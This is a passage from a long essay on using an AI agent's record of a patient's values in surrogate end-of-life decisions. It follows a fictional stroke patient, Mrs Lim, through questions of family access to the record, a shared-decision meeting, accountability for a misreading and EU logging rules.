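None of these forms of consent covers a friend whose messages appear in the record. Deleting her messages would protect her but leave replies such as "yes, I feel exactly the same", which mean nothing on their own. The impartial reader could replace the friend's message with a neutral description. He could also ask her, since she may be glad to help and may remember what prompted the exchange.

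### Words meant for one listener

People adapt what they say to whoever will hear it. Earp and colleagues note that this happens in ordinary advance care planning too, where people may stress family or religious values and play down their wish for personal freedom. They suspect that it happens in any process where others the person wants to impress may learn what she said.

If that is right, the rules on access affect what evidence the record contains. Mrs Lim might have told the agent only what she was willing to tell her son if she had known that he would read everything. A provider should therefore explain who may see the record before the first conversation, and then follow those rules. This matters most for people like Marchegiani's Alice, because the messages that best show what she had come to think are the ones she would least want her family to read.

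Mrs Lim's January message raises the same difficulty. She may have written "Do everything" because she wanted it, or because her son was frightened of losing her. Suppose the record also contained a remark from December 2025, when she told the agent that she always agreed with her son about treatment because he couldn't bear to hear anything else. That remark would be the best available evidence about what she meant in January, but it would be painful for him to read.

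He has a good claim to see his mother's remark. It would be a strong reason for giving his message little weight, and he might have an answer, perhaps that the two of them had spoken frankly at New Year. But she kept the remark from him to spare him, and showing it to him now would undo that when she can no longer explain herself.

### What relatives may lawfully see

In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* sets out what doctors may disclose. In the United States, the main federal standard is the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a health insurance law. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains how the rule applies to people who act for a patient. The table shows roughly how these rules would apply to Mrs Lim's children.

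| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter, if she has legal authority over care decisions | Doctors must give her the relevant information | The hospital must treat her as it would treat her mother, for information relevant to her authority |
| Son | Doctors can usually tell him his mother's general condition and prognosis, and may tell him more if they need his help to judge what would benefit her overall | The hospital may share information with him if he is involved in her care or in paying for it |
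| After Mrs Lim's death | The duty of confidentiality continues | Her executor may see information relevant to the executor's duties |

Neither system gives the son a right to read the record while his mother is alive. The General Medical Council warns that consulting relatives doesn't give them a general right of access to the patient's records, or to irrelevant information about, for example, her past healthcare.

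The daughter's access also has limits. HHS gives the example of someone whose power of attorney covers only artificial life support. That person counts as the patient's representative only for information about that decision. The parts that concern life support are fairly easy to identify in an ordinary medical record but much harder to identify in a record of someone's values, since a conversation about Mrs Lim's marriage might bear on whether she would accept years of depending on her daughter. A hospital that interprets relevance broadly could disclose nearly everything.

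Under the British guidance, Mrs Lim's own wishes about disclosure matter. Doctors should establish and record what a patient wants them to share, with whom and in what circumstances, particularly if she is likely to lose capacity. If she has lost capacity only temporarily, they must consider whether the disclosure could wait until she can decide. The choice about the feeding tube is probably too urgent for that, but a son's request to read all two years of conversation could probably be put off.

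A patient's death can change who may see their records. Medical Protection, an organisation that advises and defends doctors, explains that a next of kin's permission doesn't authorise disclosure. But the Access to Health Records Act 1990 allows the dead patient's executor, and anyone who may have a claim arising from the death, to apply to see health records. If Mrs Lim had appointed her daughter to make care decisions and her son as executor, he could gain access after she died that he didn't have while she was alive. So the agent should never promise her that her son won't see what she says.

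From July 2027, American hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer requests for records, according to Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026). The 15 days include the time spent checking a representative's authority, with one possible extension of 30 days. A reply could therefore take up to 45 days, and a trial of tube feeding might be over by then. So the hospital still has to decide what to show the family at the bedside, whatever the family could later obtain by a formal request.

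The American rule may not apply at all to a record that Mrs Lim kept for herself. DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026) reports that HHS does not consider HIPAA to cover personal health applications, which people use to manage their own health information. If the agent ran as such an application on Mrs Lim's phone, the rule would not stop any of her children who had the phone and passcode from reading the whole record.

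### Ways of controlling access

Within these limits, a provider can control access in several ways. Nobody appears to have compared them with real families, so the case for each rests on argument. A good design should let the son dispute a reading that relies on something he hasn't seen, and should make it hard for a relative who stands to benefit to shape the record.

Permissions that Mrs Lim set in advance would follow her wishes most closely. After any important remark, the agent could ask her who may see it. It should ask separately whether it may use the remark and whether it may show it, because she might want the December remark to count without her son reading it. That choice would be the hardest on him, since he would be arguing against evidence he didn't know existed. A relative with a stake in the outcome would also have little chance to influence her permissions, unless he was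 with her when she set them. A relative who consented as her surrogate would have much more influence. If the daughter allowed the agent to search Mrs Lim's emails but not her chats with her son, she could change its conclusion without altering the record.

Separate views for each role would let the evening nurse see what to do and whom to call, the doctor see the statements about feeding tubes, and an investigator see everything. This sensibly reduces the number of people who read private material they don't need. It works badly for a family dispute, because the daughter could argue from passages that her brother can't open. It doesn't reliably protect Mrs Lim either. Clinicians owe her confidentiality, but if they show her daughter the December remark, the daughter may repeat it to her brother during a quarrel. The hospital may have to show her the remark, since it is relevant to a decision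 she has the authority to make. It can still tell her that her mother wanted to spare her brother.

A summary can also disclose that it is incomplete. The son's version might include this notice:

> We have withheld one remark that your mother made to the agent in December 2025. The agent used it when it interpreted your January message. Someone who had no part in this decision has read the remark and can consider any objection you make.

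The notice lets him object, but he may guess what the remark was. The General Medical Council tells doctors to avoid disclosing information unintentionally, for example by confirming or denying what a relative already believes, and a notice this specific comes close to doing that. A vaguer one, such as "some material has been withheld", would protect his mother better but give him almost nothing to contest.

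Staff can reduce the problem by running the agent again without the withheld remark or any other hidden passages that make the same point. If the conclusion stays the same, they can honestly tell the son that it doesn't depend on anything he can't see. If it changes, the withheld material matters too much for staff to rely on unless someone tests it on his behalf.

The impartial reader could do this. For difficult disclosures in the public interest, the General Medical Council recommends asking a data guardian or similar expert with no direct connection to the proposed use, and a hospital could look for the same independence here. The reader would question the son without showing him the remark. Asking "What had you and your mother been talking about before she wrote to you?" could let him supply the missing context, and asking "Did she ever disagree with you about treatment?" could let him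 contradict the December remark. He would still be at a disadvantage without reading the remark, because he couldn't point out, for example, that a phrase was a family joke. For some families, keeping the person's confidence will justify that disadvantage, but the son should know about it.

A log of who viewed the record discourages idle curiosity and shows what each relative had read before adding evidence, though it doesn't help anyone contest a reading. The American rule already gives patients a right to an account of certain disclosures, and the MDU, a British medical defence organisation, advises doctors to note their justification when they disclose information about a patient who lacks capacity. But Mrs Lim can't read the log. In the United States, her daughter could ask for the account of disclosures in her place, but somebody ought to check the daughter's access too. The impartial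 reader should therefore also see the log.

### Relatives with something to gain

Earp and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with a P4 could prompt a surrogate to examine whether emotional needs, money or personal preferences are influencing her. A reflective surrogate may do this, but one who wants a particular outcome could instead use the record to find out which evidence to attack or supply.

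The law deals mainly with extreme cases. Under the American rule, a hospital may refuse to treat someone as a patient's representative if it reasonably believes that the person has abused or neglected the patient, or could endanger her, and that recognising the person would not be in her best interests. Expecting to inherit her flat is unlikely to be enough. A representative can also exercise the patient's rights, including the right to amend health information. If the daughter asked the hospital to correct a statement of her mother's, staff should add the correction and leave the original words unchanged.

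It is better to record a relative's obvious interests, such as living in Mrs Lim's home, than to exclude every relative who has an interest, which would leave only people who barely knew her. Her son may dread losing her, and her daughter may be worn out from caring for her, but they are also the people best placed to explain what she meant. The same rule should apply to the appointed surrogate, who has the most access and the most influence.

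Staff should take each relative's own account before showing them the agent's reading or the evidence behind it, so that nobody can tailor a memory to fill gaps in that evidence. This also protects the son, because the log would show that he reported a conversation before he knew it would help his case. Staff should warn him that his sister may see what he reports, much as the General Medical Council expects doctors to warn relatives that the patient may have to be told what they say.

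For the December remark, the impartial reader could start by asking the son for the whole January exchange. If it shows that he had been asking about a chest infection, the agent can give his message little weight for that reason, and nobody needs to show him what his mother said about him. If the exchange doesn't settle the question and the conclusion still depends on the remark, the reader should tell him the remark is personal and ask whether he wants it disclosed, since he may prefer not to know. If he does want it disclosed, the hospital would have to weigh his request against his mother's wish to spare him.

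## How can the record be used in a shared decision?

Mrs Lim's children and her doctor still have to decide about the feeding tube, however the impartial reader deals with the December remark. Hospitals usually try to make such choices through shared decision-making, in which clinicians explain the prognosis and the options, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together. When the patient has lost capacity, what matters to her has to be learned from other sources. *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making* (Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2023) describes advance directives and surrogates as integral sources in intensive care. The agent's record is another source about the person, but it contains no prognosis.

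The family can't say much about what Mrs Lim would want until the doctor has said what treatment is likely to achieve. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that former patients mainly agreed in retrospect to intensive neurological care if they had recovered well. Hindsight probably affected their answers, but whether Mrs Lim would want treatment clearly depends on the result. The doctor can't decide alone either. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which clinicians disagreed with patients or their surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate in about a third of cases.

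### Mrs Lim's family meeting

Suppose the hospital holds a meeting before anyone has shown Mrs Lim's children the agent's conclusion, and the children's comments in the completed record are from that meeting. A senior nurse from another ward chairs. The doctor speaks first and says she thinks Mrs Lim has about one chance in three of swallowing safely again within six weeks, but she can't yet tell whether Mrs Lim will know her family. The options are four weeks of feeding through the nose followed by a review, a long-term tube into the stomach, or careful feeding by hand, which might not give her enough food. The agent did not consider feeding by hand, so the chair adds it to the record.

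The chair then asks whether Mrs Lim ever said how she wanted others to decide. According to Funer and Hempeler, some critics of predictors stress that patients may have preferences about how others work out their wishes, as well as about treatment. A mother may want her daughter to decide even if the daughter sometimes guesses wrong. In some families, such a wish matters more than any prediction. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, describes Confucian traditions in which families usually decide together, and suggests that an agent there might help relatives negotiate instead of predicting a single preference. The quotations in a record could help with that, but a conclusion at the top of the first page would get in the way.

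Next, everyone writes down what they think Mrs Lim would choose, why, and how sure they are. They write what they would want for themselves on a separate line. The daughter writes that her mother would hate a tube, and the son writes that she would want every chance. An evening nurse writes only that Mrs Lim turned towards her daughter's voice twice this week. The doctor writes her view too, but she speaks last because the family may defer to her. Everyone writes before reading the agent's reasoning because people's answers can shift quickly once they have read it, as the ACPAgent workshops showed.

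The chair then reads out the March, November and January statements, with their dates and circumstances, and asks what each person takes them to mean. The doctor points out that Mrs Lim accepted a few weeks of feeding if recovery was "expected", and that a one-in-three chance doesn't meet that condition. The son can't find the messages that came before "do everything" and promises to look for them that night.

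The chair waits until this point to show them the agent's conclusion and the test result for age and religion. Anyone who then changes their mind has to say which piece of evidence changed it, because the others can examine a reason like "I hadn't known about the November conversation" but can do very little with "the computer agrees with her".

Two entries are still in dispute, one about how much weight the January message deserves and the other about whether Mrs Lim knows her family. The chair marks both in the record, names the person who will look into each, and doesn't put them to a vote. She then writes down the decision.

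> **Decision:** She will be fed through the nose for four weeks, and we will meet again on day 28. We have not yet decided about a long-term tube.
> **Our reasons:** In November she accepted a few weeks of tube feeding if recovery was expected. Recovery is possible but unlikely, so the condition she set may not be met. We chose the trial because it leaves the other options open while we find out more.
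> **In dispute:** We don't agree on what she meant in January, so her son will look for the earlier messages. We also don't agree on whether she knows her family, so the nurses will note what they see.
> **Disagreement:** Her daughter accepts the trial but thinks the tube will distress her mother. We will meet sooner if it does.
> **The agent:** We read its evidence before its conclusion. Nobody gave the conclusion as a reason.
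> **Decided by:** Her daughter, as surrogate, with the doctor.

People gave the reasons in this note, and they can explain or withdraw them. If the note contained only "The agent estimated 80%", the people at the second meeting would have nothing to reconsider except the number.

The review date matters because the question will have changed by then. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses neuro-intensive care as its case study, argues that predictors have not reached the clinic because their designers treat them as sophisticated copies of advance directives. It says the predictors reduce a person to a few general preferences and ignore the setting, timing and relationships involved. The paper goes too far in denying that scientific and ethical problems have kept predictors out of clinical practice, since nobody has shown that one is accurate enough for patients with severe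 brain injuries. But its practical advice is good, because doctors face a series of choices under time pressure after a brain injury, and an agent that can only report that Mrs Lim "would decline a long-term tube" is little help on day 3.

### What agreement is worth

At the meeting, the daughter may find that the agent agrees with her. How much more confident should that make everyone?

Suppose a surrogate and an agent each choose between two options that are equally likely to be right beforehand. The surrogate picks the right one 68% of the time and the agent 70%, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 0.68 × 0.70 = 47.6% of decisions and both are wrong in 0.32 × 0.30 = 9.6%. Because there are only two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so they are right in 47.6 / (47.6 + 9.6), or about 83%, of the decisions on which they agree. The first column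 below shows this calculation for 1,000 decisions. The second uses invented numbers in which each is as accurate as before but they make the same mistake more often.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 476 | 560 |
| Both wrong | 96 | 180 |
| Only the agent right | 224 | 140 |
| Only the surrogate right | 204 | 120 |
| Right when they agree | 83% | 76% |
| Agent right when they disagree | 52% | 54% |

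Agreement is useful if the errors are independent, but a disagreement gives the family almost no evidence of who is right. The agent would be right in 224 disagreements and wrong in 204, which is close to chance.

The daughter's and the agent's errors are unlikely to be independent. If both rely on the March conversation and forget its condition, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If she simply repeats the agent's conclusion, they will always agree, but her agreement will add no evidence and they will still be right 70% of the time. Writing her view first prevents her from copying the agent, but both may still rely on the same remarks. The chair should therefore ask where each view came from. If the daughter is thinking of how her mother talked while nursing a dying sister, and the agent has no record of that, their agreement is stronger evidence.

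The probability that they are right also depends on the starting assumption. Suppose that 80% of patients like Mrs Lim would decline a long-term tube. If the daughter and the agent independently conclude that she would decline, the odds that they are right are 4 × (0.68/0.32) × (0.70/0.30), or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. If they both conclude that she would accept, the probability is only 55%. But an agent that bases its estimate on her age and religion has probably used this pattern already, so including it again would count it twice.

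Families will be most tempted to use the agent when they disagree. If the son and daughter are equally accurate and take opposite sides, their views cancel out, and the agent's view decides the outcome and is right 70% of the time. This calculation also assumes independent errors and an accuracy that nobody has measured for Mrs Lim's agent. Earp and colleagues quote an argument by Biller-Andorno and colleagues that a predictor used to question surrogates or resolve their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. The arithmetic supports this kind of requirement, because an agent that is only as accurate as the relatives should not settle their disagreements.

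When people can't settle a disagreement by working out which reading is accurate, it makes sense to ask which mistake would be worse. Ahmad points out that wrongly withholding resuscitation can't be undone, whereas clinicians and families can still review the opposite error. The same reasoning supports the four-week trial, but if Mrs Lim would have refused the tube, she will have spent four weeks with it in her nose against her wishes.

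### Relatives and doctors set recorded wishes aside too

Even when people know what someone like Mrs Lim would want, they don't always follow it. A survey experiment by Nicholas and colleagues, published in October 2026, measured how often people say they would go against wishes they know. It had 5,965 participants, including 2,004 who cared for another adult (HealthDay, 2026). The table gives the share of cases in which participants recommended life-sustaining treatment.

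| The patient's advance directive | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A directive requesting treatment raised the share of recommendations in favor of it by 25 to 27 percentage points in both groups. But respondents still recommended against the treatment in 59% of cases where a patient with dementia had asked for it in writing, and in about a third of cases where the patient did not have dementia. They overrode requests for comfort care much less often.

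Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, reports a gap of about 19 percentage points between patients with and without dementia, even when the directive requested treatment, and Psychiatric News gives a similar figure. But the percentages for directives requesting treatment differ by 25.3 points. The three gaps in the table average 18.5 points, so the published figure probably covers all the kinds of directive together.

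Some of these departures may be defensible. A respondent could reasonably think that someone who asked for treatment years ago had not imagined this illness. It is also easier to overrule a stranger in a survey than one's own mother. But an earlier experiment, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, had similar results. Respondents were more likely to ignore a wish for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia, and when the patient's wishes were unclear, they tended to rely on their own.

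The January message, "Do everything", is a request for treatment. Survey respondents were most willing to set aside this kind of wish, and Mrs Lim's agent also gave it little weight. The chair could ask the meeting whether, if the message had read "no more treatment", anyone would dismiss it for not naming a specific treatment. If they wouldn't, they need a better reason for discounting the message she sent.

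### Evidence, advocate or proxy

In the meeting above, the agent supplied evidence and people made the decision. Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined a wider range of roles. Some saw the agent as a decision-support tool and others as a highly autonomous proxy. A personal advocate fell between the two. It would learn a person's preferences and speak for them in conversations about care, and Sim and colleagues consider it the most promising role.

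An agent acting as an advocate would have no job except to speak for Mrs Lim, while everyone else at the meeting has some other concern, whether grief, exhaustion or a full ward. But an advocate argues for a reading, and the evidence that written reasons can sway people without helping them notice errors is a reason to be wary of giving an agent that job. It could have a narrower role, such as reminding the meeting that nobody has discussed the November conversation, without arguing for a conclusion.

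An agent acting as a proxy would go further, since its conclusion would stand unless a human refused to sign it. Funer and Hempeler describe an even stronger proposal, which would give an "autonomy algorithm" authority to decide, ahead of relatives, for patients with no legally authorised surrogate. A signature seems a weak safeguard, because a tired doctor who sees only the conclusion has little basis for refusing. And if the agent is no better than relatives, there is no reason to make its conclusion the default.

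Many clinicians and ethicists would keep a human surrogate however the technology develops. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that involving one is imperative. In an emergency, she said, doctors resuscitate a patient until they can reach a surrogate or judge that resuscitation is no longer indicated. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, in *Keeping the humans in the loop*, also argue that human surrogates remain necessary. As Earp and colleagues summarise their case, people who know a patient intimately can sometimes offer better insight into her values and preferences. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko also worry that leaving a decision to doctors and software alone could make doctors more paternalistic, and they want friends and support workers to take part.

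Earp and colleagues mostly agree. They want use of the P4 to be optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it, with families saying whether and how they want to use its predictions. They also want hospital policies to ensure that people remain responsible for the decision. The surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* wanted much the same. The main disagreement is about whether following the predictions would stay optional in practice. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* considers how much a prediction about a mother's preferences should count against the judgement of her family, who believe that treatment no longer benefits her and that her condition conflicts with her values. Courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests, so the clinical team might feel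 bound by the prediction even if everyone calls it advice.

A related objection is that relatives who disagree with the agent will face a new burden of proof. Earp and colleagues reply that clinicians already expect families to give reasons, and that a family who don't want to argue with a prediction can choose not to look at it. The first reply is fair, but the second works only if everyone makes the same choice. Mrs Lim's son can't avoid the agent's conclusion once his sister has quoted it to him.

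### Is a correct prediction a choice?

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate agent. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, accepts that AI may soon be able to predict which treatments a patient would prefer. Elsewhere he argues that this would not respect the patient's autonomy, because autonomy is more than having one's preferences satisfied. The patient does nothing when an agent predicts their choice, so even a correct prediction is not an act of self-determination.

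According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues now agree that respecting autonomy can't be reduced to satisfying preferences, but hold that it comes in degrees. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. If autonomy means sovereignty, the patient has to understand the options, weigh them and decide, and neither a prediction nor a surrogate's guess helps her do that. If it means authenticity, the decision has to fit the patient, and a more accurate prediction serves her better.

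So Annoni's argument is a good reason to rank the agent's conclusion below anything Mrs Lim decided herself, but not below her daughter's guess. The daughter's authority comes from Mrs Lim's decision to appoint her, an act of self-determination that no level of accuracy can replace.

Mrs Lim could have given the agent some authority in the same way. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Milian and Bhattacharyya for a "P4-Assisted Living Will", in which people would consent to the predictor's use and check its output against their values while they still had capacity. Mrs Lim talked to her agent for two years, but she confirmed none of its interpretations, and the record doesn't show that she ever agreed to its use in a decision like this one, so her daughter has the better claim to authority.

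### Relief and pressure for the surrogate

Having the authority to decide can also be a burden. David Wendler, who helped to propose the original predictor, said on the podcast GeriPal that some data suggest a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards, and that these can last for months or years. Earp and colleagues hope that a predictor would make relatives feel they were not solely responsible for the decision. They think it might particularly help someone who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and suddenly has to decide for that parent.

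This is plausible when the agent agrees with the surrogate, but they disagree in 428 of 1,000 decisions in the first column of the arithmetic, and in 260 even when their errors overlap. A daughter who stops treatment against the agent's advice may wonder for years whether the advice was right. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that such conflict could itself cause stress and say this needs testing.

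Until somebody tests it, other kinds of help seem safer. The doctor can make a recommendation and take responsibility for it, so that the daughter doesn't have to pick from a list of options. The decision note can record that several people reached the decision together. The daughter could also ask to see the evidence without the conclusion. Her mother's words may comfort her more than a percentage, and they can't contradict her as directly. The chair should explain beforehand that the agent and a relative will often disagree, and that this doesn't mean the relative has failed.

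### When the person can still take part

People with dementia usually lose capacity gradually and may be able to decide with help for a long time. During that time, the record should help them make their own choices. Hsu and colleagues built PreCare, a set of three AI assistants for advance care planning, partly because people may otherwise document decisions that don't fit their values. It is meant for people planning ahead, but a similar approach could support decisions in early dementia.

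Suppose Mrs Lim had developed dementia instead of having a stroke, and now had a chest infection and had to choose between going to hospital and staying in her care home. A nurse would explain the two options simply and ask what she thought, at a time of day when she was at her best. Only after that, the nurse would read out something Mrs Lim had said before, perhaps that she slept badly in hospital, and ask whether she still felt that way. If the nurse began with "you've always said you hate hospitals", Mrs Lim might well agree just to be polite. The nurse should leave the agent's conclusion out of this conversation, since Mrs Lim is there to answer.

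Her answer may conflict with the record. Ahmad calls treating outdated values as current preferences the "frozen self" error. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Improving Support for Families When a Loved One with Dementia Needs Surgery* advises families to follow the patient's current preferences in most cases, since earlier statements may no longer reflect her values. For example, the family should respect the current wishes of a patient who once said she would have surgery if it could cure her cancer but now doesn't want it because she dislikes being in hospital. The guidance treats unrealistic goals differently, such as when a patient wants surgery so that she can travel alone again but surgery may not make that possible.

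The default is sensible, but a patient who no longer understands that she has cancer is not exactly changing her mind when she refuses surgery. Some people also state wishes now to govern a time when they will think differently. Mrs Lim's March refusal was about a future in which she no longer knew her family, and it would be pointless if any sign of contentment in that future cancelled it. But she would be the one living with or without the tube, and she may enjoy a life she once expected to find unbearable. Neither consideration always outweighs the other. Overriding a present refusal may also mean holding her down, which is a practical reason to give it weight.

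The record can still help when the family can't tell what Mrs Lim would have chosen. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that preference prediction should also be used to improve best-interests decisions. A note that she liked having the radio on and hated being alone at mealtimes might matter more on an ordinary afternoon than anything she said about tubes.

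Both kinds of evidence could appear on day 20 of the trial after Mrs Lim's stroke. Suppose she smiles whenever her daughter comes in, and pushes the nurse's hand away whenever the feed starts. The smile suggests she knows her family, so the March refusal may not apply. The push is harder to interpret, so the nurse should have someone check the tube, add both observations to the record, and ask the chair to bring the second meeting forward.

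## Who answers for a misreading, and how can it be contested?

Suppose that at the second meeting Mrs Lim's daughter and the doctor decide to stop tube feeding, partly because of the agent's reading, and Mrs Lim dies. Three months later her son finds the missing January messages on an old phone. He had told his mother about a neighbour who could no longer speak or swallow after a stroke, and asked what she would want in that position. She answered, "Do everything." The agent had given that message little weight, and now seems to have misread her.

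Her son may want an explanation of why the agent discounted the message. If he had found the messages earlier, he could have contested the reading before anyone acted on it. He may also want somebody to pay compensation or face discipline, which depends on liability. Even a full explanation would not have let him stop the decision. If he had contested the reading successfully, that would not have shown that anyone was careless, because an agent can draw a reasonable conclusion from incomplete evidence and still be wrong. And a doctor who never opened the record might be at fault even if the reading was right.

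Mansi and colleagues distinguish information about people's legal rights from information that isn't about the law but can support a legal claim, such as a doctor's notes. The reasoning record is the second kind. Staff should know that a lawyer may read what they enter, but the record will be worse for everyone if this makes them write less.

### Tracing the error

A misreading can begin when the agent gathers evidence (elicitation), when it draws a conclusion (inference), when somebody puts the conclusion into words (presentation), or when people act on it (reliance).

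| Failure | How it could happen to Mrs Lim | What in the record would show it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The agent received "do everything" in January and never asked her what she meant | The history: message added, no question to her, no change to the conclusion | Developer; care provider, if it switched such questions off |
| Inference | The agent discounted the message for naming no treatment, or relied on her age and religion | The reason given for the message's weight, the removal tests and the log | Developer; care provider, if it skipped the tests |
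| Presentation | A summary left out the message or one of her conditions | The saved text that each reader saw, compared with the full record | Whoever wrote or approved the summary |
| Reliance | The doctor treated the reading as an advance directive, or the daughter simply deferred to it | The views they wrote beforehand and the reasons in the decision note | Clinician; care provider, if it gave no training or time; surrogate, within limits |

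In this version of events, elicitation looks like the most serious failure. The agent had the message while Mrs Lim could still explain it, and asking her one question would probably have settled what she meant. The inference was also weak, since a vague message can still be sincere. Presentation was probably not a cause, because all three summaries mentioned the January message. Reliance is harder to judge. The people at the meeting knew that nobody had explained the message, but whether they should have waited depends on how hard anyone had looked for the rest of the exchange. Mrs Lim's son had the rest all along, and an investigator should tell him this gently.

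A developer may argue that its agent only supplies information and that people make the decision. That defence is fair for a tool that finds quotations, but weaker for an agent that puts its own conclusion at the top of the page. The doctor is more exposed to blame. Mansi and colleagues report that doctors are fully liable for harm from decisions made with a hospital's in-house AI system if they are the final decision makers. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites an argument that automated systems create "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors they could not fully control. A doctor with ten minutes and a one-sentence summary is in roughly that position.

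The daughter should be able to explain her decision, but many US states protect surrogates who act in good faith. A hospital that blamed her for believing its summary would be shifting its own responsibility onto her.

### Staged accidents with robots

Nobody appears to have published an investigation of a real misreading by an agent of this kind. The closest rehearsal of one comes from RoboTIPS, a British research project on accidents with robots that work among people.

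Winfield and colleagues worked through a fictional case in a 2020 paper. Rose, an elderly woman, slips from a chair while reaching into a high cupboard. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and a paramedic sees her care robot wandering aimlessly, although it should have called for help. The investigators interview witnesses and read the robot's data recorder. They use why-because analysis to link events to their causes, including things that should have happened but did not. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one.

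The fictional investigators conclude that the robot did not cause Rose's fall but failed to raise the alarm. It had lost its connection to the hub that linked the sensors in her home, and regular cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its own sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it also depended on the hub, so wearing it would not have helped. The recorder had no entry for the fall, but it showed that the robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with its connection. Rose probably had not understood these requests.

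The same method would separate the question of why the agent misread Mrs Lim from the question of why nobody caught the mistake. Her son's phone is relevant to both questions.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in April 2022 in which the project staged the accident with a real Pepper robot. The volunteers came from the robotics laboratory and were all men, so Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole scenario. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the robot and the scene, read the recorder's data and interviewed the witnesses, whose accounts were not always reliable. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended changes to how the home operated. Winfield did not publish the detailed findings because he planned to repeat the exercise, so outsiders can't tell how much the answer depended on the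 recorder. The organisers also knew what had happened and could check the investigators' answer against it, but nobody could do that for Mrs Lim.

In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) had earlier used an online version in which participants played witnesses to the aftermath. Webb and colleagues treat the recorder's data as another form of witness testimony, which is also a sensible way to treat an agent's record.

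A later exercise shows more clearly what such data can't establish. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two fictional warehouse incidents staged in a robotics laboratory in February 2024. Paul, who wore a powered suit that helps with lifting, scuffled with a co-worker, Mike, who fell. Paul then went back to work alone and was hurt when a box fell on him. The investigators were confident about the second incident because every reading from the suit dropped to zero when it lost power. But they could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had stopped it from storing muscle-sensor data. It also took readings only once a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

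The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but its discussion accepts that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. It recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. An agent's log needs something similar, because an empty week in January could mean that Mrs Lim wrote nothing or that the agent had lost access to her messages.

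The investigators said they should have read the data before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. A hospital could have one investigator start with the log and another with the family, then have them compare conclusions before exchanging evidence.

### Adapting the recorder

The project proposes an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for it. Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum (a short code computed from the contents to reveal damage). Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, so Mrs Lim's son would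 have somebody to telephone.

Other parts of the draft would not suit an agent that interprets values. The field for a decision and its reason is optional, and so is the robot's version number, though an investigator would need both. When the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest. That makes sense for a collision, but it could erase Mrs Lim's most important statement, which was about a year old when she had her stroke. The draft also plans a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but offers little protection against somebody who edits an entry and recalculates the checksum. If the developer, the hospital and the family may end up in a dispute, the log needs a digital signature and a copy that none of them controls alone.

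Aviation investigators keep their work separate from any attempt to assign blame so that people will speak openly. A hospital could do the same, with one team working to prevent future misreadings and another handling the son's complaint. The son could reasonably object if the safety team kept the log to itself, so both teams should have the same record and log. Only what staff say in safety interviews should have special protection.

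Rose's neighbour found her on the floor, so everyone knew something had gone wrong. A misreading leaves no such sign, and most families will never find an old phone. Hospitals should therefore also review a sample of cases that nobody has complained about.

### What European law gives the family

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that cover accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign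 this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The six-month minimum would have been too short for Mrs Lim, because a hospital could have deleted the log of her March 2025 conversation by that autumn, before the message that seemed to conflict with it arrived.

As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26, but they allow the European Commission to limit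 some requirements, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already protects people equally well.

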